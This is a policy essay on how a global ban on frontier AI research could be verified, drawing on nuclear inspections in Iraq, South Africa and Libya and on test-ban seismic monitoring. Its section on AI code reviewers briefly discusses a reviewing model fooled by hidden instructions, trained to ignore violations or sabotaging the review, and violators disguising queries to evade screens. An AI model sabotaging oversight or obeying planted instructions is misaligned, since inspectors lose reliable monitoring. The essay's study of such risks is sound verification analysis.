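Frontier research also takes rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI lab, put the number of people worth trusting with a giant computing budget at under 150. A wider count, which includes everyone who attends the top AI conferences, is about 70,000. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track several hundred people and notice if some stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But the inspectorate would have to recruit from much the same group.

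### Twenty-eight ways to police research

In the June 2026 paper on research bans, Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic with few resources. The paper's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups, and Scher ranks those in each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Scher does not sort them by the knowledge they require, but the differences in required knowledge are fairly clear.

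| Target | Number | Ranked first | Need little knowledge of AI research | Need current knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Warrants, interviews, sting operations, lie detection | Choosing which researchers to watch |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Signed statements by staff, record-keeping, monitoring of work devices | Reviewing research plans and papers, judging unexplained gains in ability |
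| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Blocking models that are not on an approved list | Judging training code, data and experiments |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing AI systems that can do AI research | Guarding model weights and trade secrets | Testing whether a model can do AI research |

Scher singles out whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for finding secret projects, automated monitoring for watching declared organisations, and reviews of training runs for spotting new methods. Whistleblowers need safety and a reason to come forward more than they need an expert listener. The American securities regulator offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

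Authorising an inspection takes evidence and political consent. Under the MIRI draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But the decision requires consensus in a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, even if the inspectors had years of frontier experience.

Interviews are a partial exception, because a researcher might describe forbidden work in harmless terms, and only someone who knew the field would ask the right follow-up question. An investigator could bring such a person along, though.

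Secret data centres are the hardest problem for Scher, because most of the expert methods, including code review, work only where inspectors are already present. Reviewing known sites helps indirectly, since researchers who make a discovery on a small secret cluster may want to use it on a large one. The largest clusters would be monitored, and an unfamiliar method in a training run there would be evidence of forbidden research. A government that had hidden enough chips for the full run would avoid this check.

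### Is it new, and does it matter?

Inspectors who have the code may have to decide whether a method is new, whether it is dangerous, and whether the rules need to change. These decisions require different amounts of expertise.

Scher and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs, which would let inspectors tell fairly easily whether a method is new. An inspector would compare the submitted code with the list and ask about anything that did not match. This would still take skill, because the same method can look very different in two programs and a violator might disguise it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that inspectors at AI companies would need specialised knowledge of the technology and of how developers work. But they could get much of that knowledge by reading code, and the list would not change much during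 a halt.

Drawing up the list would be harder because companies keep many of their methods secret. An inspector who knew only the published research might mistake an old company method for a new one, so each developer would have to file its methods confidentially when the halt began. People who had recently worked at the leading companies could check whether the filings were complete, but their knowledge would be most useful in the first year or so.

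Under the MIRI draft, a research division with a representative from every member state would decide what belongs on the list. It would sort restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that must stop, and it could move the boundary later. The draft would restrict training methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and ways to train across many small unmonitored sites. Medical diagnosis and other specialised uses would remain unrestricted, so the division would have to notice when a method from a medical project could also improve general-purpose models.

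The consultants of 1946 wanted the best informed agency in the world for a task close to this one. Even without running a lab, the division would have one good source of information, because member states would have to give it access to all supervised research. It would see work from several countries and companies, probably more than the staff of any single lab see now. But Scher points out that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and reading about an experiment does not show what would happen at a thousand times the scale.

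The best argument that research restrictions provide for a global lab is that it could run larger experiments. If a method looked modest at 10²⁰ FLOP, the lab could try it at 10²³ and 10²⁵ and tell the division whether it needed banning. An inspectorate without access to such runs would have to ban some harmless methods to be safe, or allow some dangerous ones.

A smaller, verification-only lab could do part of the same work by testing new methods at several small sizes and looking for gains that increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. However, they had the benefit of hindsight, and the faulty recipe for training data shows that small tests can mislead. Precise forecasts are unnecessary, though, if the rule is to ban any method whose advantage seems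 to grow. This rule would block some improvements to permitted AI, but governments that had already agreed to halt frontier development might accept that.

### Can a model do the reviewing?

Human reviewers could not read everything that thousands of engineers write. Scher's first choice for declared organisations is to have an AI system screen all their code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only a short finding, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. People would then examine the flagged cases. This would protect trade secrets, and the inspectorate would not have to hire hundreds of experts. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs.

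Inspectors would first need to know that the reviewing model had seen all the code, that it was competent, that nobody could trick it with instructions hidden in a file, and that it was not sabotaging the review. A government would hardly accept the word of a rival country's company on any of this. The company might have trained the model to ignore certain violations, and no known test can reliably rule that out.

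Inspectors could test the reviewing model by planting violations in ordinary code. If it found 95 of 100, that would show only that it was good at finding the kinds of violation they had thought of. Writing realistic examples takes people who follow current research, but they need not have trained a frontier model. Each side could also run its own reviewing model on the same code in a secure facility, and a person would check whatever either model flagged. A violator would then have to fool two unrelated models, but there would be more false alarms.

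A global lab could offer a reviewing model whose development both sides had watched from the first line of training code. A verification-only lab could not train such a model from scratch if the job needed frontier ability. Joint training would make it harder to insert a deliberate flaw, but it would not show that the model had no harmful aims of its own.

This plan is also in tension with another of the 28 mechanisms. Scher wants to prevent the development of models that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But a model that understands advanced AI research well enough to police it can probably do some of it, so a ban that succeeded in preventing such models would leave only weaker models to review research.

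Inspectors could similarly use AI to screen what people ask existing models to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that such a screen can miss most violations and still work, because a serious research project needs many queries. A screen that caught only 1% of forbidden queries would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 such queries. This assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, but a violator who found a reliable disguise could use it every time. People would still have to check the flagged queries, which takes enough expertise to tell forbidden research from a student's homework.

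### When AI systems do the research

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) interpret a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies as claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the employees are right, a ban signed in a few years would face a very different problem.

A secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run one afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore run AI that does the work of a small research team, leaving nobody to interview or to report the project. Interviews and whistleblowing, which are the cheapest mechanisms and need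 the least AI expertise, would lose much of their value.

The expert mechanisms would not fill the gap, because they work only on monitored chips. Inspectors could screen what models do on those chips or allow only approved models to run. Scher thinks either method would give high confidence only if monitoring covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Automating research would make some monitoring easier on those chips, since inspectors could record everything an AI system did as a researcher with fewer legal and moral objections than if they watched a person.

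Automated researchers might still run short of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if there is enough training compute to use them. A secret team of AI systems might then discover excellent methods but need more chips to benefit from them. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell writes that even millions of virtual researchers may find it hard to divide up their work and combine the results. Neither limit would slow the systems much if they found a method that worked well in small training runs.

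To set the permitted cluster size, governments would need to know how much research existing models could do on 16 chips. An inspectorate could test whether the models can rediscover old methods, but those methods are probably in their training data. A better test would have the models look for new methods. That is forbidden research, so the treaty would have to exempt whoever ran the test. The exempt body would need capable models and a small cluster, but it would not have to train its own frontier model.

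## What did nuclear inspectors know, and where did they learn it?

In 1946, the consultants warned that an agency which only policed would soon know too little. The record of the IAEA, founded in 1957, is the closest thing to a test of that claim, because the agency sends out inspectors but runs no enrichment plants and builds no weapons. Its staff have mostly known enough for routine checks. In Iraq, South Africa and Libya, they also needed knowledge of weapons or enrichment that few or none of them had. States that had built weapons or enrichment plants supplied that knowledge or had trained the people who did. The agency's worst failure, in Iraq before 1991, came more from limits on what inspectors were allowed to see and what governments told them than from gaps in their expertise.

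### Keeping accounts of uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the operators' books with shipping records, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Then they do a sum:

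unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should end with 90 kg. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, they must decide whether somebody took 2 kg or the measurements were slightly off. The IAEA's yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a state to make a first bomb.

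Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits. For environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles that reveal what people have handled in the building. Sampling takes more skill than it seems to. Kelley (2023), an American weapon engineer who inspected in all three countries, was among the first inspectors to take such samples in Iraq, and recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that they had no training. They collected soil, which naturally contains so much uranium that the samples were useless. Later, samples became contaminated at the IAEA itself, and the results led to false accusations against Iraq. The agency then developed strict sampling rules, which Kelley considers a model for future inspections.

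New inspectors usually have a background in physics, chemistry or engineering and spend several months learning the agency's methods. They need to know how a nuclear plant works, where material can collect in the pipes and how an operator might falsify a measurement, none of which requires knowing how to design a bomb.

### Twice a year at Tuwaitha

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Before 1991, inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly testing several ways to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235). Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections that uncovered the secret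 programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991.

Those inspections followed the Gulf War, in which a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA set up an Action Team outside its normal structure, with the right to enter any site and question anyone. The first 35 members, who arrived in May, included experienced IAEA inspectors and outside specialists in enrichment and weapons. According to Davis and Kay, the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers nominated these specialists.

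The team visited a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, that Iraq described as a transformer factory. During the war, the complex had looked like a possible missile factory or centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium gas by spinning it very fast, but the team ruled out both during the visit. They also noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would use and had many identical electrical cabinets. One building drew its power from 132 one-megawatt transformers. The team knew that Iraq's explanation was wrong, but they did not yet know what the complex was for.

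### A method that everyone had written off

Tarmiya was a calutron plant. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. Atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter and follow a tighter curve, so they land in a different collector. The United States enriched uranium this way at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then dropped the method because diffusion plants worked better.

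Thorne reports that experts from the wartime calutron programme studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. One veteran, John Googin, reviewed inspection evidence that year. He was a chemist who had joined the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in 1944 and still worked there. The official history of Y-12 credits him with quickly identifying the sites where Iraq was trying to build calutron plants. But there were also reconnaissance pictures, which showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. A defector also described working as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project, and Davis and Kay write that this testimony made the puzzle much easier to solve. This other evidence makes it hard to tell how much the veterans' experience contributed.

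The next team got its proof by arriving unannounced at a military compound on 28 June. While guards refused to let the team in, some members climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove 30 km around the compound and photographed the trucks, despite being shot at by Iraqi security men. The discs on board were parts of calutron magnets. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

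Iraq had designed the main building at Tarmiya for 70 calutrons. Eight were running when the bombing began, and workers were assembling 17 more. At full performance, the plant could have made 15–30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq had produced far less. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives the declared output as 640 grams at an average of 7.2% uranium-235 and about 685 grams at 3%. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of the IAEA's 25 kg yardstick.

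The 1946 consultants had feared that an inspector looking for another Oak Ridge would miss a compact new invention. In Iraq, experts missed a program that used calutrons, Oak Ridge's old enrichment technology, because they no longer expected anyone to build them. Davis and Kay call this a major error by the IAEA, independent experts and intelligence agencies, some of which served countries with the world's most advanced enrichment industries. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the scientific literature described calutrons more completely than any other enrichment method. Iraq's engineers started from this published work and added modern computer controls.

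The case only partly supports the expertise argument. People who had built calutrons helped to recognise them, but their experience was 46 years old. An international enrichment laboratory in 1991 would probably have been working on centrifuges or lasers, and its staff might have dismissed calutrons as everyone else did. A global AI lab that trained only the newest kinds of model could overlook older methods in the same way.

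### Closed doors and unshared secrets

We can separate the reasons inspectors missed so much before 1991 by using the accounts of Kelley, Thorne, and Davis and Kay. The last column is a judgement based on what they report about the agency's staff.

| What Iraq hid | Could routine inspectors see it? | Who outside Iraq knew? | Could IAEA staff have recognised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya | No, the buildings were undeclared | Apparently nobody | Probably not |
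| Centrifuge programme | No, for the same reason | Western intelligence agencies | Doubtful, since the IAEA had no centrifuge experts |
| Uranium production at the Al Qaim fertiliser plant | No, for the same reason | The United States | Probably |
| 3 grams of plutonium, made secretly with a declared reactor | In principle, because they inspected the reactor | Apparently nobody | Yes |
| Bomb design and explosives tests | No, because safeguards covered nuclear material | The United States knew of a weapon programme | No |

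Only the plutonium was clearly within reach of an ordinary inspection. In theory, the IAEA could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had never done so in Iraq, and no government had given it evidence that would have justified one. According to Davis and Kay, governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence in those years, and its directors would probably have refused any. A team of bomb designers with the same access rights would have visited the same quarter of Tuwaitha.

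The inspection timetable was another weakness. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel to a bomb once the routine inspection of November 1990 was over, when the next visit would have been about six months away. More frequent visits would have made this plan riskier, regardless of what the inspectors knew about weapons.

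The inspectors' lack of knowledge became the main obstacle only in May 1991, when they could enter the buildings. Kelley thinks the Action Team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants on its own, and says that knowledge of the weapon programme had to come entirely from foreign experts. Kelley was one of the specialists the United States lent to the team, so may rate their contribution highly. But Thorne, a former senior member of the IAEA's safeguards staff, also says the calutron veterans and the intelligence agencies played an important role.

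The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary extra agreement between a state and the agency. A state that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make sensitive equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there within two hours. With this right, they could have asked to see the rest of Tuwaitha.

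Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure under the stronger system, whereas the older one had repeatedly missed undeclared sites. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems. The Protocol gave inspectors access and more to interpret, but no new expertise. They now had to judge whether a research programme made sense, as well as whether the nuclear material accounts balanced.

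### What borrowed experts cost

The centrifuge inspectors in Iraq came mostly from the United States and from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the three countries that jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco. Western agencies had tracked Iraq's purchases for years, so these inspectors arrived with the serial numbers of the machines they wanted to find. Most of the American inspectors worked in intelligence offices of the Department of Energy, which runs the US weapon laboratories. Kelley writes that all of them were trained in both intelligence analysis and weapon technology.

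In September 1991, a team of inspectors, about 90% of them American, searched two office buildings in Baghdad. They found calculations for an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium. Iraqi forces then held the inspectors in a car park for about four days. A searcher had recognised two Arabic reports on the weapon programme in time for the team to smuggle them out, and these reports guided inspections for years afterwards.

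Much of the useful knowledge had little to do with weapons. When rumours spread that a dam was hiding a nuclear site, an American dam engineer inspected it and found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of an alleged underground reactor. Some of the best information about the extent of the programme came from its safety department, which had arranged firefighting for every site. When the team asked Germany for "physicists" in 2002, most of those who replied were young high-energy physicists with no experience of engineering or weapon programmes. Kelley blames both the wording of the request and the German authorities' handling of it.

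Borrowing experts also made the inspectors dependent on the governments that lent them. The United States initially offered a nuclear emergency team of several hundred people with its own aircraft. The team would have overwhelmed the rest of the mission, and inspections by a single country that had just led the war would not have been credible. Even with a mixed team, American officials managed the early inspections so closely that they annoyed the Action Team's leaders. The UN commission that oversaw the effort later let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. Kelley thinks this damaged the commission's reputation beyond repair. Experts employed by the 1946 Authority might also have had divided loyalties, but their careers would not have depended on one government's intelligence service.

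The inspectors also learned on the job, and by 2003 the IAEA team had been studying Iraq for almost twelve years. When the United States suggested that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were centrifuge parts, the inspectors went through the files of the trading company involved. They found that the tubes were too cheap for the American explanation to make sense, and that their specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket. After the invasion, a large American survey confirmed nearly all of the team's findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

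Later that year Libya gave up its own programme, and this time the IAEA could send in-house centrifuge experts. Kelley attributes this to the experience the agency had gained in Iraq. It had acquired this expertise in little more than a decade, without running a centrifuge plant. It could have learned even more, but in 1991 the Action Team feared that its mission might end at any moment and destroyed Iraqi centrifuge rotors before anyone had fully studied them.

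### Checking a bomb that no longer existed

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but did not mention nuclear weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that this inventory was complete (IAEA, *The Agency's Verification Activities in South Africa*). To do that, inspectors had to work out how much uranium the country's enrichment plants had ever produced.

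Some of those involved describe the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory. The team used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operations from the plants' detailed records. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the documents to check for forgery. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says there was too much highly enriched uranium to explain as reactor fuel, so the IAEA would have had to raise the possibility of a weapon programme itself. Accountants who had never seen a bomb could therefore find signs of a weapon programme in the records.

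In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes seven gun-type devices, a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. The inspectors had to confirm the destruction of weapons they had never seen. Perricos recalls that they did not know what a nuclear weapon consisted of or how they would handle one.

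The participants disagree about who supplied the missing knowledge. Perricos says the South Africans did not want weapon experts to see the design, so he and a Norwegian colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault matching numbered parts to the records for each bomb. Kelley writes that he happened to be the one weapon engineer on the IAEA's payroll with the necessary clearance, and that he investigated the whole weapon claim in about 30 working days. According to von Baeckmann and his co-authors, the IAEA added several weapon experts to the team.

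These accounts may describe different parts of the same job. Someone patient who reads the language can match a numbered part to a file, but judging whether the parts, workshops and test sites add up to a complete weapon programme requires knowing what such a programme needs. Either way, inspectors spent much less time on the weapon work than on the uranium accounts, which took hundreds of working days. The agency did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010.

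All this was possible because South Africa was open with inspectors and gave them access to any site linked to the former programme. Under the only two limits agreed in advance, inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers or ask about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs.

Afterwards, inspectors watched as trucks took the South African weapon records into the desert to be burned. In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa. Some turned up in 2008, but somebody shredded them. Most of the experience left with the people who had taken part.

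### One day with the drawings

Libya announced in December 2003 that it had been trying to make material for nuclear weapons. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but had never received the rotating parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The network had also supplied documents on how to design and build a bomb. Western intelligence learned of these documents only when Libya revealed them.

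The IAEA did not want to keep the documents because it had no secure way to store them. Member states agreed that two inspectors, Kelley and a French colleague, could read them. Both were trained weapon engineers whose own governments had cleared them for such secrets, and they had one day to read the documents. The documents then went under seal to the United States and Britain for safekeeping, although they still belonged to the IAEA.

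The two engineers used the drawings to list the machine tools, explosives and facilities that Libya would have needed to make the parts, then visited about 20 sites, including universities and explosives plants. In missile factories they found vacuum furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The factories handled no nuclear material, so an ordinary safeguards inspector would have had no reason to go there, and the IAEA's safeguards department soon dropped them from its inspection list. Kelley criticises this decision. The problem was the reverse of the one in Iraq, because the inspectors had the right knowledge but the agency's narrow mandate kept it from using what they had found.

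The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make weapon components, and found no sign that anyone had tried to develop a weapon. Parts of the history remained uncertain because documents were missing. In such cases the agency called Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that nothing contradicted them but it had too little evidence to confirm them. The inspectors also could not determine whether the drawings Libya gave up were its only copy.

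When the same two engineers visited a biological weapon plant, they could tell that it was not a nuclear facility, but not what it was for.

### Why the agency cannot keep weapon designers on hand

Under Article I of the NPT, the five recognised weapon states may not help any state without nuclear weapons to get them. Article II obliges the other states not to seek or accept such help. The IAEA recruits its inspectors from more than 100 states without nuclear weapons and has no security clearances of its own. If it taught all its inspectors how a bomb works, it could spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain. Kelley adds that passing on weapon designs would violate the agency's statute.

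The agency therefore relies on citizens of weapon states who already have the knowledge and can share very little of it with anyone else. In public, the two engineers in Libya could say that the drawings showed metal and explosive parts consistent with an implosion weapon, but they could not confirm or deny that the drawings were accurate. Other governments had to take their word for the rest. The same secrecy rule makes it difficult for international inspectors to measure real warheads.

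The fear of leaks was reasonable. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run much of the weapons programme, defected to Jordan in 1995, a UN commission brought a contract interpreter to the interview. The defector demanded that the interpreter leave, saying "He works for me!" National governments also make mistakes. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office published captured Iraqi documents containing sensitive information about bomb design, and the inspectors had to ask Washington to take them down.

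### A permanent supply of outside skill

For everyday work, the IAEA borrows expertise through member-state support programmes. The United States set up the first in 1977, and by the early 2020s roughly twenty governments and the European Commission had one. The programmes pay for new instruments, train inspectors and lend specialists. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, contributed to the technology for inspections in the 1990s, and the Savannah River laboratory designed a programme that sampled Iraq's rivers for signs of secret plutonium production and found none.

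In one less successful joint project, the IAEA's Iraq team and Canada's nuclear regulator tested whether satellites could tell a fertiliser plant, which might be extracting uranium, from a cement factory. The results were ambiguous because the sensors of 2002 were not precise enough.

The IAEA sends samples to its own laboratories near Vienna and to a network of outside laboratories, which had about two dozen members in the early 2020s. It labels environmental samples with codes so that analysts do not know which country they came from, and it can send parts of the same sample to different laboratories. This lets it use laboratories in weapon states without having to trust any single one. The network resembles a verification-only lab spread over many countries, because its members develop and run detection methods for the agency, though some also work on weapons for their own governments.

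Inspectors needed knowledge of weapons or enrichment mainly when they entered a suspected or former weapon programme and had to work out what a building, a part or a drawing was for. Engineers who had seen such things before could usually tell them, and didn't need to be at the forefront of weapon design. Kelley's figures for the weapon inspections in South Africa and Libya add up to about 60 working days. Keeping an international weapon laboratory open for decades would have been a very expensive way to supply expertise for so few days of work.

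But the IAEA could borrow this knowledge because the weapon states kept their laboratories running for their own purposes. A complete halt to frontier AI would leave no legal equivalent of those laboratories, so inspectors would have to rely on people who had trained large models before the halt. The calutron veterans show that such people can still be useful after more than four decades, but their expertise is eventually lost when they die. Googin died in January 1994, less than three years after he identified the Iraqi sites.

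## Can a ban be checked without knowing how the weapon is made?

Some bans can be checked without knowing how the weapon is made. The IAEA needed weapon engineers in Iraq to work out what unfamiliar buildings and parts were for, but other nuclear checks are narrower. Seismologists who have never designed a bomb can usually tell when one has gone off, and physicists have partly worked out how to confirm that a sealed box contains a warhead without learning the warhead's design. AI chips partly meet the conditions these two checks depend on, but the abilities of AI models mostly do not.

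### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network with 307 of its 337 planned facilities operating by February (CTBTO, 2026). CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) describes four kinds of station. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low sounds in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

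Seismic stations mostly record earthquakes, and an analyst can learn to tell these from explosions without knowing how a bomb works. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement to reach each station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Sliding rock also makes stronger sideways and surface waves than an explosion of similar size, and many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill.

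Seismic waves do not show whether a blast was nuclear or chemical, so analysts look for radioactive xenon, a fission product that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock. They use weather data to trace the gas back to its origin, and they have to rule out other sources. Sometimes they find no xenon, because its escape depends largely on whether the underground cavity leaks or collapses, as Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear Monitoring System* (2017) explains.

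### What the seismologists learned from bombs

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. They proposed about 180 monitoring posts. Their conclusions about underground explosions relied largely on a single contained test, an American explosion the year before with the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

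In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Swedish scientists chaired it, although Sweden had no nuclear weapons. Over the next twenty years, the group designed a system for sharing seismic data and tested it in three international exercises. The last exercise became the prototype for the test-ban treaty's monitoring network.

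Still, the science depended on real nuclear explosions. Seismologists estimate the size of a test with a relation of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Seismologists found *a* and *b* by measuring explosions of known size, and the values depend on the rock. Commonly used figures are 3.92 and 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the Soviet one in eastern Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08, but someone who applied the Nevada figures to it would estimate 470 kilotons. The difference mattered because a 1974 treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the United States accused the Soviet Union for years of exceeding it. In 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site.

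Weapon tests also showed how well a cheating country could hide a test. In 1966, the United States set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity made the seismic signal about 70 times weaker.

The detection methods drew on weapon development, but the people who devised them did not have to develop weapons themselves. They needed recordings of enough explosions whose place, time and size were known, and scientists in Sweden or Norway could record other countries' tests. Researchers later found partial substitutes for these tests. In 1993, an American team set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel to compare its signals with those of nuclear tests.

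### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's main real trial. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that the stations detected all six declared tests, including the first, when the network was only about 60% complete. The table covers four of them, using yield estimates that Yao and colleagues published in 2018, as listed in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The two tests in 2016 had estimated yields of 11 and 18 kilotons.

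| Test | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Stations that recorded it | Area within which analysts placed it | Radioactive xenon at the network's stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.5 | 22 | 880 km² | After two weeks, in Canada |
| May 2009 | 8 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| February 2013 | 14 | 96 | 181 km² | After about 55 days, in Japan and Russia |
| September 2017 | 109 (± 49) | 134 | 109 km² | None |

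The network improved partly because it had more stations and partly because the later bombs were bigger. Its xenon results are less impressive. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), analysts can class an explosion as nuclear only once they detect matching radioactivity, and the network found none from the largest test. Few people doubted it was nuclear, since North Korea had announced it and faking it with chemical explosives would have taken roughly 109,000 tonnes of TNT. The nature of the 2009 test is slightly less certain. By one estimate the site held in more than 99.9% of the radioactivity, but Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* also considers the possibility of a non-nuclear explosion staged to look like a nuclear test.

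The CTBTO sends its data to all member states and leaves it to their experts to decide what an event was. A government that distrusts the United States or Russia can have its own seismologists look at the same recordings.

The treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The monitoring network operates anyway. The United States completed its share of the infrasound stations in October with one in Antarctica, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). But nobody can use the treaty's right to inspect a suspected test site until it enters into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection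 in November, Kommersant (2026) reported.

A dispute over China shows why that right matters. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two very small events near the alleged site, 12 seconds apart. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Based on the Kazakh figures, that is very roughly 5 tonnes of TNT, or a few hundred tonnes if China muffled the blast in a large cavity, as Washington alleges. The network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and the CTBTO says it cannot determine the cause from its data. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) adds that nobody has announced any radioactive traces. An expert on bomb design could not identify the cause from these recordings any better,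 but a team on the ground might find evidence.

### A green light and a red light

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count. The two arsenals shrank from more than 60,000 warheads to about 16,000 without anyone verifying what was inside them, according to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). If a future treaty requires states to dismantle warheads, inspectors will have to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead. The owner will not let them look inside, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others learn the design.

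An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passed. In 2007, Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, started to design one together. A detector records gamma rays, whose energies show which radioactive material is in the container. An electronic unit compares these energies with agreed values, turns on a green or a red light, and deletes the data. The owner has to be sure that the device does not store secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) therefore call joint design essential. Each country built its own prototype from standard parts that the other side could take away and examine.

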